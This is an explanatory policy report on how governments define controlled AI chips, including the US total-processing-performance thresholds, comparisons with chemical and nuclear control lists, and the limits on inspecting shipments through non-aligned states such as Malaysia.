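# Defining controlled AI chips and limiting inspections of shipments to non-aligned states

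## What is being controlled, and who are the non-aligned states?

Export controls on AI chips are laws that require companies to get a government's permission before sending certain processors, or computers that contain them, to certain countries or customers. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the standard example. The United States has had the most far-reaching of these controls since October 2022, mainly against China. A government that imposes such controls has to define which chips they cover and then find out where those chips went, and it has to do much of this tracking in countries that are not aligned with it.

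The sale of one server to a data centre in Malaysia illustrates most of the terms used here. A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, and a data centre is the building that houses, powers and cools it. NVIDIA's own server, the DGX H100, contains eight H100 chips, according to NVIDIA's *Now Shipping*. It is about 36 cm high, 48 cm wide and 90 cm deep, and weighs up to 130 kg, according to NVIDIA's technical guide. That is too heavy for one person to lift, but easy to put on a plane. All eight chips sit on a single 24 kg board, and according to NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, many organisations have built their own servers on that board. The same eight chips can therefore be shipped in servers sold under many different names, or on the board alone.

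A single server can run models or train small ones, but training a leading model takes a cluster of hundreds or thousands of servers wired together to work on one problem. A government that worries about such training therefore has to track many servers, which may arrive a few crates at a time. Malaysia is a natural place to look because CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has drawn nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021.

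### From the factory to the user

Shipping the server from California to another country is an export. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, requires the seller to get an export licence for this server unless the chips are going to a company headquartered in the United States. The rule was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs these controls. BIS defines a licence as its authorisation for an export, a re-export or another regulated activity.

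If the plane stops in Singapore, the server is in transit there. The stop does not change the legal destination, because the Bureau of Industry and Security treats goods that pass through other countries as an export to the country where they will end up. If the server reaches Malaysia and the data centre later sells it to a buyer in Vietnam, that is a re-export, which the Bureau's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as a shipment from one foreign country to another. American rules still apply to the goods after they leave the US, so a re-export can need its own US licence even when neither the seller nor the buyer is American. A sale to another firm in Malaysia is an in-country transfer, and can need a licence too. Diversion means any delivery to a user or country that the licensing government did not authorise.

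Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to export US AI chips. The permit requirement also covers chips that pass through Malaysia in transit or change ships or planes there (transhipment). Profit by Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025) reports that shippers must give at least 30 days' notice.

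On a licence application, the Bureau of Industry and Security distinguishes several parties to a shipment, some of which may be the same company. A trading firm in Singapore might pay for a server (the purchaser), and a freight agent in Kuala Lumpur might take delivery and pass it on (the intermediate consignee). A data-centre company might then receive it on its own account (the ultimate consignee), and a tenant of the data centre might run it. The tenant would be the end user, the person abroad who receives the item and ultimately uses it. End use is what the end user does with the item or, in the University of Arkansas at Little Rock's glossary, a detailed description of what the ultimate consignee intends to do with it. Sellers can't protect themselves by failing to ask about these things, because the Bureau counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge and infers that awareness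 from a person's "willful avoidance of facts".

The end user can be hard to identify. Many data centres offer colocation, in which the operator provides floor space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. An MBSB Research analyst said in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) that these operators may know little about who finally uses the computing power. Malaysian regulations do not require them to name end users, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper also reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, though nobody has published the customer lists that would confirm it.

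A firm in Shanghai that rents time on the eight chips over the internet fits the definitions even less well, because it uses the chips without receiving anything. For years BIS advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to that advice.

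### What the controls were for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. *The United States Announces Export Controls*, a 2023 note in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports BIS's reasoning that advanced chips and supercomputers could help China plan military operations, build autonomous weapons systems, design nuclear and other weapons, and track its own citizens. The rule restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and to the software and machines for making them. It also covered chips from foreign factories that depend on American technology, as practically all foreign factories making the most advanced chips did. Washington has since tightened some controls and loosened others. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case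 review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. The newest texts use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older ones use "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" because an executive order changed the term, but they refer to the same chips.

China is one of the target states, meaning the states that the controls are supposed to keep from getting the goods. US rules put China in Country Group D:5, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as the countries under a US arms embargo. The rules treat Macau in much the same way.

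### Four ways of standing outside

Malaysia neither imposes the controls nor is their target. People use at least four terms for this position, drawn from different bodies of law and politics.

In export control, a third country is any country other than the exporter and the target, so Japan, an American ally, is a third country just as Malaysia is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses the phrase this way for places where Chinese customers might rent American chips. A country doesn't have to do anything to become a third country, and it gains no rights from the status.

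A state is neutral only when other states are at war and it takes no part. It then has duties and burdens under the law of war. One burden is that the warring states may stop its merchant ships and search them for goods bound for the enemy. The United States and China are not at war, so Malaysia is not neutral between them in this sense, even though its politicians often decline to choose sides. A few states, such as Switzerland, have committed in advance to staying neutral in any war.

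A non-party is a state that has not joined a particular treaty, so the term is only meaningful once the treaty is specified. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties calls such a state a "third State". A treaty generally binds only the states that have consented to it. For AI chips, non-party status is still hypothetical because there is no treaty yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) places the international proposals at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage".

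The Non-Aligned Movement is a group of about 120 states. It grew out of a 1961 conference in Belgrade, and its founders wanted to stay out of the Cold War blocs. Membership imposes no rules about chips, cargo or inspection, and members can still be involved in the present dispute. Iran and North Korea, for example, are both members under US arms embargo.

A state can hold some of these positions but not others. No chip treaty exists, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can stand in for one in a comparison. Ansari reviews at least one proposed chip agreement modeled on it.

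| State | Third country for US chip controls on China | In a war between the US and China | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Non-Aligned Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Yes | Neutral if it stays out | Party | Member |
| India | Yes | Neutral if it stays out | Non-party | Member |
| Switzerland | Yes | Neutral by standing commitment | Party | Not a member |
| Thailand | Yes | US ally; neutral only if it stays out | Party | Member |

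Thailand is the easiest country to misclassify, because it belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement but is also a military ally of the United States. The United States, which imposes the controls, is itself not a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the main treaty on who may board whose ships.

None of the four terms exactly describes the states whose cargo causes the difficulty. Here, "non-aligned state", without capitals, means a state that has joined neither the coalition that controls the chips nor the target, whether or not it belongs to the Movement. Deciding which states fit this definition takes judgement. Malaysia, for example, cooperates with the United States on smuggling but has not joined US policy. It still lets the chips in without a licence, welcomes Chinese customers, and decides for itself who gets a permit to send chips out. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip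 on US AI chip shipments* therefore goes too far in concluding that the permit rule of July 2025 effectively makes Malaysia an extension of US export controls.

### Why the definition decides the inspection

The technical question of how a government defines an AI chip and the diplomatic question of who may inspect a shipment in Port Klang limit each other.

The broader the definition of a controlled chip, the smaller the share of covered shipments customs can inspect. Suppose 10,000 crates of computer equipment pass through a port in a month. A control on "graphics processors" might cover 2,000 of them, including gaming cards, while a control on powerful data-centre accelerators might cover 40. A customs team that can open 50 crates a month could check all 40, but only one in forty of the 2,000. The broad definition also covers many importers who have nothing to do with AI, and they will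 complain to the non-aligned government.

Malaysia has already faced this choice. Its planned law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processors (GPUs) they import. The Jakarta Post reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the requirement will apply only to GPUs under US export controls. This spares operators with ordinary hardware, but it also means that the US control list determines what Malaysia inspects, and that this will change whenever the US government revises the list.

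But a narrow definition helps the customs team only if they can tell which 40 crates to open, and that depends on what the definition is based on. A product name is on the invoice and usually on the box, so an officer can check it against a list in a minute or two. US rules rely mainly on a calculated figure for computing power (total processing performance, in control-list entry 3A090). An officer can't get that figure by looking at a chip. He has to identify the model, which means having someone open the server if he doubts the label, and then trust the maker's published data.

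If the definition of a controlled chip depends on its purpose, inspectors can't tell whether a chip is controlled by opening the server. Johari wants restricted chips to come into Malaysia for domestic use and not for re-export, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On arrival, a server that will stay looks the same and has the same papers as one that will leave in six months. The minister said that some parties rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which relays the national news agency Bernama. To catch that, someone has to inspect again later, or at least compare import records with export records, as the ministry said in November 2026 that it was doing with customs. The American exemption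 for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for customers, is even harder to check because it depends on what a Chinese client is running on the machine.

Written disclosure can replace some of this, but only if it names the GPU models. A count alone does not show whether any of the GPUs are restricted. Electricity bills are weaker evidence. The Vanguard USA cites the technology site Tom's Hardware, which argues that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of accelerators in a building from its power consumption alone.

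Ansari points out that the US controls rely on someone being able to verify the end user and end use after the sale, and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. He is arguing for monitoring devices in the chips, so the gap suits his case, but it does exist. In November 2026, with the American rule already in force, Malaysia's trade ministry said that it did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China.

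The inspections a state will accept also limit how controlled chips can be defined. A non-aligned government may agree to show foreign officials its import papers but refuse to let them into its data centres. A definition based on a chip's purpose is then close to unenforceable in that country, and a coalition that wants results has to choose a definition that officials can apply to papers, such as a list of model names and serial numbers. A manufacturer can get around such a list by selling nearly the same chip under a new name.

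## How can a control list say what it covers?

The simplest way to define controlled goods is to list model names. Treaties and export rules also define goods by class, by a performance threshold, by what the maker designed them to do, or by what the buyer wants them for. Most lists combine these methods, sometimes within one entry.

Four tests are useful for comparing definitions. The first is certainty, meaning whether a trader can tell before shipping if a good needs a licence. The second is coverage, meaning how many of the worrying goods the definition catches and how many harmless ones it also catches. The third is durability, meaning whether the definition still works after the products change. The fourth is how easily a customs officer or a foreign inspector can check whether a good meets the definition.

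### Names

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states, has three lists of chemicals called Schedules. One entry in the *Annex on Chemicals* of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, reads in full "Ricin (9009-86-3)". The number comes from a registry of chemical substances. Such an entry is hard to make clearer or easier to check, because a trader can compare the number with the invoice and a laboratory can test the powder.

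Names work well for chemicals because a molecule stays the same whatever it is called. The European Union's control list, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), applies a chemical's listing to anything with the same structural formula "regardless of name or CAS number". A chip's maker can print any name on it, so names do badly on coverage and durability for chips.

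### Described classes

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses). The EU copies Wassenaar's dual-use list into its own law. Entry 3A001.a.9 of the EU list reads in full, "Neural network integrated circuits".

Read literally, those words cover any chip built for AI, under any name, and perhaps the processor in a phone that recognises faces. A trader can't tell where the class ends. The EU apparently did not want to rely on the phrase either. In 2025 it added a note directing readers to a new entry, 3A501.a.16, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. The H100 exceeds that threshold, with a TPP of 15,824.

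A described class can be precise if its members can be described exactly. The Convention's first entry is a chemical formula with several variable parts, and it gives two nerve agents, sarin and soman, as examples. For families like this, the OPCW annex counts every combination of the listed parts as listed, including those nobody has made, so a few dozen entries cover a very wide range of chemicals. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's authority for the treaty, reports that member states had declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023. Chips have no equivalent of a structural formula, so precise definitions of a class of chips usually rely on numbers.

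### Performance thresholds

The best-known threshold in arms control comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of exporting states. Its strictest controls apply to rockets that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996) uses a lower range to define which missile deliveries members tell each other about, covering missiles that can reach "a range of at least 25 km".

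A threshold applies whatever a product is called, so renaming the product doesn't avoid the control. Traders can also tell definitively whether a product is covered, provided that the rule fixes how to measure it. Fixing the measurement is harder than it sounds. A rocket flies further with a lighter payload, so the missile regime has to account for users trading range for payload or payload for range. The EU's entry for one type of microwave amplifier has eight frequency bands, each with its own power limit, and some bands contain further limits.

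The main weakness of a numerical threshold is that it goes out of date. Ordinary products improve until they cross it, and makers can design products that stay just below it, so governments have to keep changing it. In 2002, for example, Wassenaar's members lowered the minimum size for a covered warship from 750 to 150 tonnes. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) can't be estimated by eye, as a ship's size can from the quay.

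### Design

Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing nuclear material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, uses the same phrase throughout its list. Drawings, specifications, orders and marketing are evidence of what equipment was designed for. The design of a uranium-enrichment centrifuge leaves little doubt about its purpose, because hardly anyone would build that machine for another reason.

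AI chips are harder to cover with a design test because their makers design them for many customers. The same accelerator can train a language model, forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion. The test could depend only on whether the maker meant the chip for data centres or for AI work in general. The maker knows, but has a reason to give a misleading answer. An inspector who opens the server sees a circuit board, which is weak evidence of the maker's intent.

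A list can also exempt goods based on what they were designed for. The EU does not control certain microwave chips under its amplifier entry if the maker specially designed them for other applications, such as telecommunications or cars. A similar exemption for gaming cards would leave many harmless sales uncontrolled, but it would also give makers a reason to call more products gaming cards.

### Purpose

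Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The type and quantity of the chemical must also fit the purpose, so a company can't justify a warehouse of nerve agent by saying it is for research.

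This wording covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Its value became clear in 2018, when attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia. The poison, a Novichok nerve agent, was not on any Schedule. CBW Events explains that it was still a chemical weapon, because any toxic chemical becomes one when somebody uses it to cause harm.

In export law, the equivalent is a catch-all control. Article 4 of EU Regulation 2021/821 requires a licence for unlisted goods if the authorities tell the exporter that the goods are, or may be, intended for one of three uses:

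- nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles that could deliver them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported illegally.

An exporter who knows of such a use must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. The contents page of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) also lists a statement on controlling unlisted dual-use goods.

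The three uses in Article 4 do not include training a commercial chatbot. A government worried about powerful AI models in general would have to add a new prohibited purpose and define it. Even then, the trader would often have to guess the customer's plans, and the inspector would have to find out what was running on the machine. Of the five methods, purpose is the best for coverage and durability but the worst for certainty and checking.

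The Convention avoids this problem by using different texts for the two jobs. What the treaty bans depends on purpose. The Schedules list the chemicals for members to declare and inspectors to check, and according to the annex they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A chemical that is not on the Schedules is not routinely checked, but it can still fall under the ban. Export controls can combine the methods in much the same way, with a short list for customs officers and a catch-all rule for cases where investigators learn something about the buyer.

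### Four hard cases

Four products show how differently the methods work. The first is a new accelerator nearly identical to a controlled chip but with a new name. The second is a gaming card, a graphics card for home computers that can also run AI models. The third is a package that joins two smaller chips, each below the threshold, so that they work as one. The fourth is a reprogrammable chip, usually a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits the buyer arranges after purchase by loading a file.

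| Method | New accelerator, new name | Gaming card | Two smaller chips in one package | Reprogrammable chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Missed until someone adds it | Covered only if listed | Missed unless the package is listed | Covered only if listed |
| Described class ("neural network" chips) | Covered | Arguable | Covered if the class includes packages | Arguable: depends on what the buyer loads |
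| Performance threshold | Covered | Covered if fast enough | Covered if the rule adds the chips together | Hard to measure |
| Design | Covered if the maker meant it for AI | Not covered | Covered if the maker meant it for AI | Usually not covered |
| Purpose | Depends on the buyer | Depends on the buyer | Depends on the buyer | Depends on the buyer |

Gaming cards are mainly a problem of coverage. Suppose the threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000, and the best gaming card reaches 5,000 this year and 7,000 next year, so that next year's card needs a licence. A government can raise the threshold and leave some AI accelerators uncontrolled, or keep it and require licences for gaming cards. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a third approach, keeping goods with large civilian markets on its list under lighter rules. Its Schedule 3 covers chemicals that may be produced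 in large commercial quantities, including phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use to make plastics.

Suppose each of the joined chips has a TPP of 4,000. Neither would need a licence alone, but the package has a TPP of 8,000 if the rule adds them up. The EU has a general note against hiding controlled parts inside uncontrolled goods, which applies when the part is the "principal element" and can feasibly be removed. That note helps with an H100 inside an unlisted machine, but not with the joined chips, because neither is controlled on its own.

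Adding together the chips in a package also raises the question of whether to add together separate chips on one board, since eight of those can work on the same problem. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) describes the new EU entry for computers as covering those that contain at least one chip from the new chip entry. A server with eight chips of 5,000 each would therefore fall outside it, even though its total of 40,000 exceeds that of two H100s.

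A simple speed test doesn't work for reprogrammable chips because their speed depends on the file that the buyer loads. The EU list instead uses features that the buyer can't change. It controls these chips if they have more than 700 digital input and output connections, or if their fast data links can send at least 500 gigabits per second in total. It also controls custom chips whose function the manufacturer does not know if, for example, they have more than 1,500 terminals. These features are easy to look up but are only rough proxies for how useful a chip is for AI.

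### Closed and illustrative lists

A closed list covers only what is on it. An illustrative list gives examples of a wider category, often after "including but not limited to". The Convention's Schedule 1 uses both. Its entry for nitrogen mustards covers only three named chemicals, while the sarin entry describes a family of chemicals and gives two examples after "e.g.". The American version from BIS is more explicit and introduces the same two examples with "Not limited to the following examples".

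How much an illustrative list covers depends on the general description in front of the examples. The sarin entry leaves little room for argument because the chemical formula defines what is covered. A rule on "advanced AI chips, including but not limited to the H100" would depend on the word "advanced", and a trader with a slightly slower chip would have to ask an official whether the rule applied. The open wording gives the government flexibility against renamed products, but it is somewhat less fair, since people can go to prison for breaking export rules. States at war face the same choice when they publish lists of contraband. With an open-ended list, a non-aligned state that has agreed to inspections also risks having somebody else decide later what it agreed to.

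### Who can change the list

Any list of products goes out of date, so the procedure for changing it matters almost as much as the wording. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, any member can propose a change to the Schedules. The Executive Council, a smaller body of members, has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends approval and nobody objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and normally takes effect 180 days after members receive notice. The process takes about a year if each stage runs to its limit.

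If a member objects, the full Conference decides. It tries for consensus first, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* allows a two-thirds vote after a 24-hour delay. Amending the treaty itself, including the general purpose criterion, is much harder because a single negative vote defeats the amendment. One state can therefore block a change to the broad definition, but it can't block a change to the list on its own.

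The Novichok case tested this procedure. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals, and Russia made a proposal of its own. According to TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*, Russia objected at first but relented, and the members adopted both proposals by consensus. This was in November 2019, more than a year and a half after the poisoning. Chemistry World reports that these were the first additions since the treaty came into force in 1997. The members didn't need a two-thirds vote, though the possibility of one may have discouraged holding out.

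Wassenaar has no such vote. Its founding text requires consensus for every decision, so any of the 42 members, including Russia, can block a new entry. The missile regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group also work by consensus. Wassenaar decisions don't bind traders directly. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that most changes take effect only when a member writes them into national law, although Israel's law refers to the list "as periodically updated". Each government also makes its own licensing decisions. France, Russia and Ukraine recorded in a footnote that they regard the dual-use list as a reference list.

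After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia vetoed several additions. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that this led a growing number of states, and the EU, to adopt their own controls. Helder's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* names the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom among them and warns of a patchwork of rules.

In May 2025 the EU's member states told the European Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission then used those commitments as grounds for adding the blocked items to the EU list, which WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes as a move to sidestep the veto. The new entries, including the chip entry 3A501.a.16, have numbers in the 500s. Hogan Lovells' *EU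 updates dual-use control list* notes that the EU list had never before included items that the international regimes had not agreed on. AEB's *Check your material master*, a software company's guide, notes that the EU usually updates its list every year, so the 6,000 figure needs checking against the latest text.

Wassenaar still functions for less contested items. Its members met in December 2025 and updated the lists, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Some governments would like to go further without Russia. WorldECR (2024) reports that American and European officials had discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", either by excluding Russia or by continuing without it. A smaller group could agree on chip entries faster, but its list would look more like one side's to the countries outside the group.

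India has been a Wassenaar member since 2017 and has the same veto there as Russia or the United States, but it has no vote on the EU's 500-series entries or on American ones. Malaysia is not a Wassenaar member and has no vote on any of these lists. A Malaysian officer looking for "controlled" chips has to know whose list to use. Malaysia's government has chosen the American list for its planned data-centre law.

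## How do US rules measure an AI chip?

The Commerce Control List, the US list of dual-use goods, gives each kind of good a classification number, and the most powerful chips fall under entry 3A090. The entry defines these chips by performance instead of naming products. It covers a chip if its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much arithmetic it can do per second, is high enough. It also covers some chips with a lower TPP if their performance density is high enough. Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits.

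| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | Chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | Chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre |
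| 4A090 | Computers, circuit boards and components that contain 3A090 chips |
| ".z" paragraphs | Goods in nine other entries that also reach the performance levels of 3A090 or 4A090 |

Paragraphs a and b date from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced a longer version. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the original rule. The Bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation. The November 2026 rule seems to have left the thresholds unchanged. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes changes to a note under paragraph a about chips that factories make for outside designers, but mentions no new thresholds.

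According to Squire Patton Boggs, the December 2024 rules added paragraph c, which covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Once the memory is inside an H100, the whole package counts as a processor under paragraph a.

Entry 4A090 covers both the DGX H100 server and the 24 kg board inside it. The ".z" paragraphs exist because some goods already had a different number. For example, a server that encrypts data may belong in entry 5A992, and if it contains H100s it becomes 5A992.z. The 2022 rule covered such goods through the phrase "any other item" on the list that reached the same performance. The 2023 rule named the entries instead, and Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) lists all nine. Naming the entries is clearer for exporters, but a customs officer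 who searches shipping papers only for "3A090" and "4A090" could miss a server full of controlled chips.

### The calculation for an H100

Neural networks spend most of their time on one operation, which is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate. The formula for total processing performance is:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

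The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. The 2 is there because chip makers count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition.

Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. That is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so the TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The halving and doubling cancel out, so in practice one can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. The die measures about 814 mm², which gives a performance density of 15,824 / 814, or about 19.4. Both results are more than three times the thresholds in paragraph a.

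Density makes no difference for the H100, because its TPP alone is enough, but it matters for smaller chips. A chip exactly at both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,800 and a density of 5.92, would have a die of about 811 mm², almost the size of the H100's. If a maker split that design into three chips of 270 mm², each would have a TPP of only 1,600, but a buyer of all three would have the same total TPP. They still meet the density test because each has a density of 5.92.

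The original 2022 rule measured a chip's processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips, so a fast chip with slow links could fall outside the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau learned that some chips outside the rule were nearly as good for training AI models as those it covered. The Bureau then replaced link speed with performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

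### Choices inside the formula

Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones. The H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a threshold based on speed alone would give it two very different scores. Multiplying the speed by the bit length mostly removes the difference. At 8 bits the H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives this figure. The 16-bit result, 15,824, is slightly different only because Nvidia rounds its published speeds.

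When the formats give different scores, the highest one counts, so a chip can gain TPP from a format that many users don't need. National Law Review's table lists Nvidia's B200 at a TPP of about 36,000 and the later B300 at about 54,000. The increase comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful mainly for running finished models. The two chips are about equally fast with 8-bit numbers, so a company that trains its models at 8 bits would gain little from the extra 18,000.

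Another choice is whether to count sparsity, a shortcut for networks that contain many zeros. If at least two of every four numbers in a network's weights are zero, the H100 can skip them and work up to twice as fast. Nvidia's advertised 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second includes this speedup, and would give a TPP of 31,664. US rules count only the dense speed, without the shortcut. That seems right, since the extra speed exists only for networks trimmed to fit the pattern. But someone working from a brochure can get a score that is wrong by a factor of two, because 1,979 is both the H100's dense speed at 8 bits and its sparse speed at 16 bits.

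For packages with several dies, the rule adds up the TPP of all the processing units. The B200's TPP of 36,000, for example, is the total for its two large dies. Two chips that are uncontrolled separately can therefore be controlled when packaged together. The density calculation also adds up the dies' area, but counts only logic dies with non-planar (raised) transistors, which factories have used since roughly the 16-nanometre generation. Two identical dies therefore have the same density as one. A maker could lower the density by adding an idle die, but a cheap older die with planar transistors wouldn't count, and a package with a TPP above 4,800 is controlled whatever its density.

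The US chip controls add up total processing performance (TPP) within a package, but not across separate packages. Like the EU's entry for computers, entry 4A090 covers a board of separate chips only if at least one of them is controlled in its own right. The November 2026 rule adds up TPP across whole data centres, but only to limit how much computing power those data centres provide to Chinese and certain other customers.

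These figures are all theoretical peaks that the maker publishes, so a trader can calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet without testing the chip. If the maker falsifies the data sheet, the classification will be wrong.

### Gaming cards

Paragraphs a and b would cover many gaming cards if the numbers were the only test. US rules therefore exempt chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

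Nvidia uses the same die design, about 295 mm² in area, in a data-centre card, the L4, and a gaming card, the RTX 4070. Both cards have a TPP of about 1,900 and a density above 6, so both meet the thresholds in paragraph a, but only the L4 is controlled.

The exemption ends above a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022, has a TPP of about 5,285, so it falls under paragraph a even though it is a gaming card. The rules include licence exceptions for chips not meant for data centres. As Mondaq described them in 2024, an exporter could notify the Bureau of a shipment to China and wait 25 days for an answer. Shipments to countries in two less restricted groups needed no notice.

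Exempt cards still work in a data centre, but the cap of 4,800 limits how much each one can contribute.

### What chip factories have to presume

Many chip companies, including Nvidia, design chips but pay other firms to make them. A foundry makes the dies, and a packager mounts them, connects them and tests the result. The foundry can look up the TPP of a well-known product, but for a new chip from an unfamiliar customer it has to rely on what the customer tells it.

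In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. It later explained why this was not enough. Chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the thresholds of 3A090. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have a separate packager combine them into something more powerful. Performance is hard to judge from a design file, and contracts sometimes barred the foundry from analysing the file at all.

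So in January 2025 the Bureau turned the question around. Foundries and packagers must now presume that any logic chip of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer is a data-centre chip under paragraph a. That takes in processors for phones, cars and a great many other things. The rule therefore offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is one that the Bureau has approved, or is an "authorised" designer under the rule's criteria. The foundry can then rely on the designer's classification of the chip.
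- The foundry packages the chip itself and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager on the Bureau's approved list attests to the same thing.

The Bureau chose these measures because the companies can check them. A foundry knows which process it is using, and it can establish the transistor count with the packager. It estimates the count by multiplying the typical number of transistors per square millimetre for its process by the area of the die. A 200 mm² die with 100 million transistors per square millimetre has about 20 billion, which is under the limit. Buyers can't evade the limit by ordering small dies and joining them later, because two of these dies in one package count as about 40 billion. The 2025 rule also scheduled higher limits of 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for packages without high-bandwidth memory.

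Transistor count is only a rough substitute for TPP. A large server processor can have far more than 30 billion transistors but do too little AI arithmetic to come near the thresholds. Its maker will usually rely on the designer route instead.

That route has two grades, approved and authorised. To become approved, a designer applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and a government committee reviews the application. Authorised status depends mostly on where the company has its headquarters. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that only designers based in Taiwan or in US Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which are largely American allies and partners, can qualify. Israeli designers can't, so they need approval. Authorised status was meant to be temporary. In April 2026 the Bureau extended automatic authorised status to 31 December 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security,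 2026). After that, a designer has to apply for approval and keeps authorised status for 180 days while it waits.

Small design firms without approved status were the main users of the transistor-count routes, according to the Korean trade reporter 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. The list of approved packagers had 24 companies worldwide, including Samsung and five other Korean firms.

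The November 2026 rule closed both transistor-count routes to designers that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 (which include China and Russia), Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. 이 says the rule targets Chinese investors who set up front companies in Southeast Asia, split a design to keep each part under the transistor limit, and have it made in South Korea or Taiwan.

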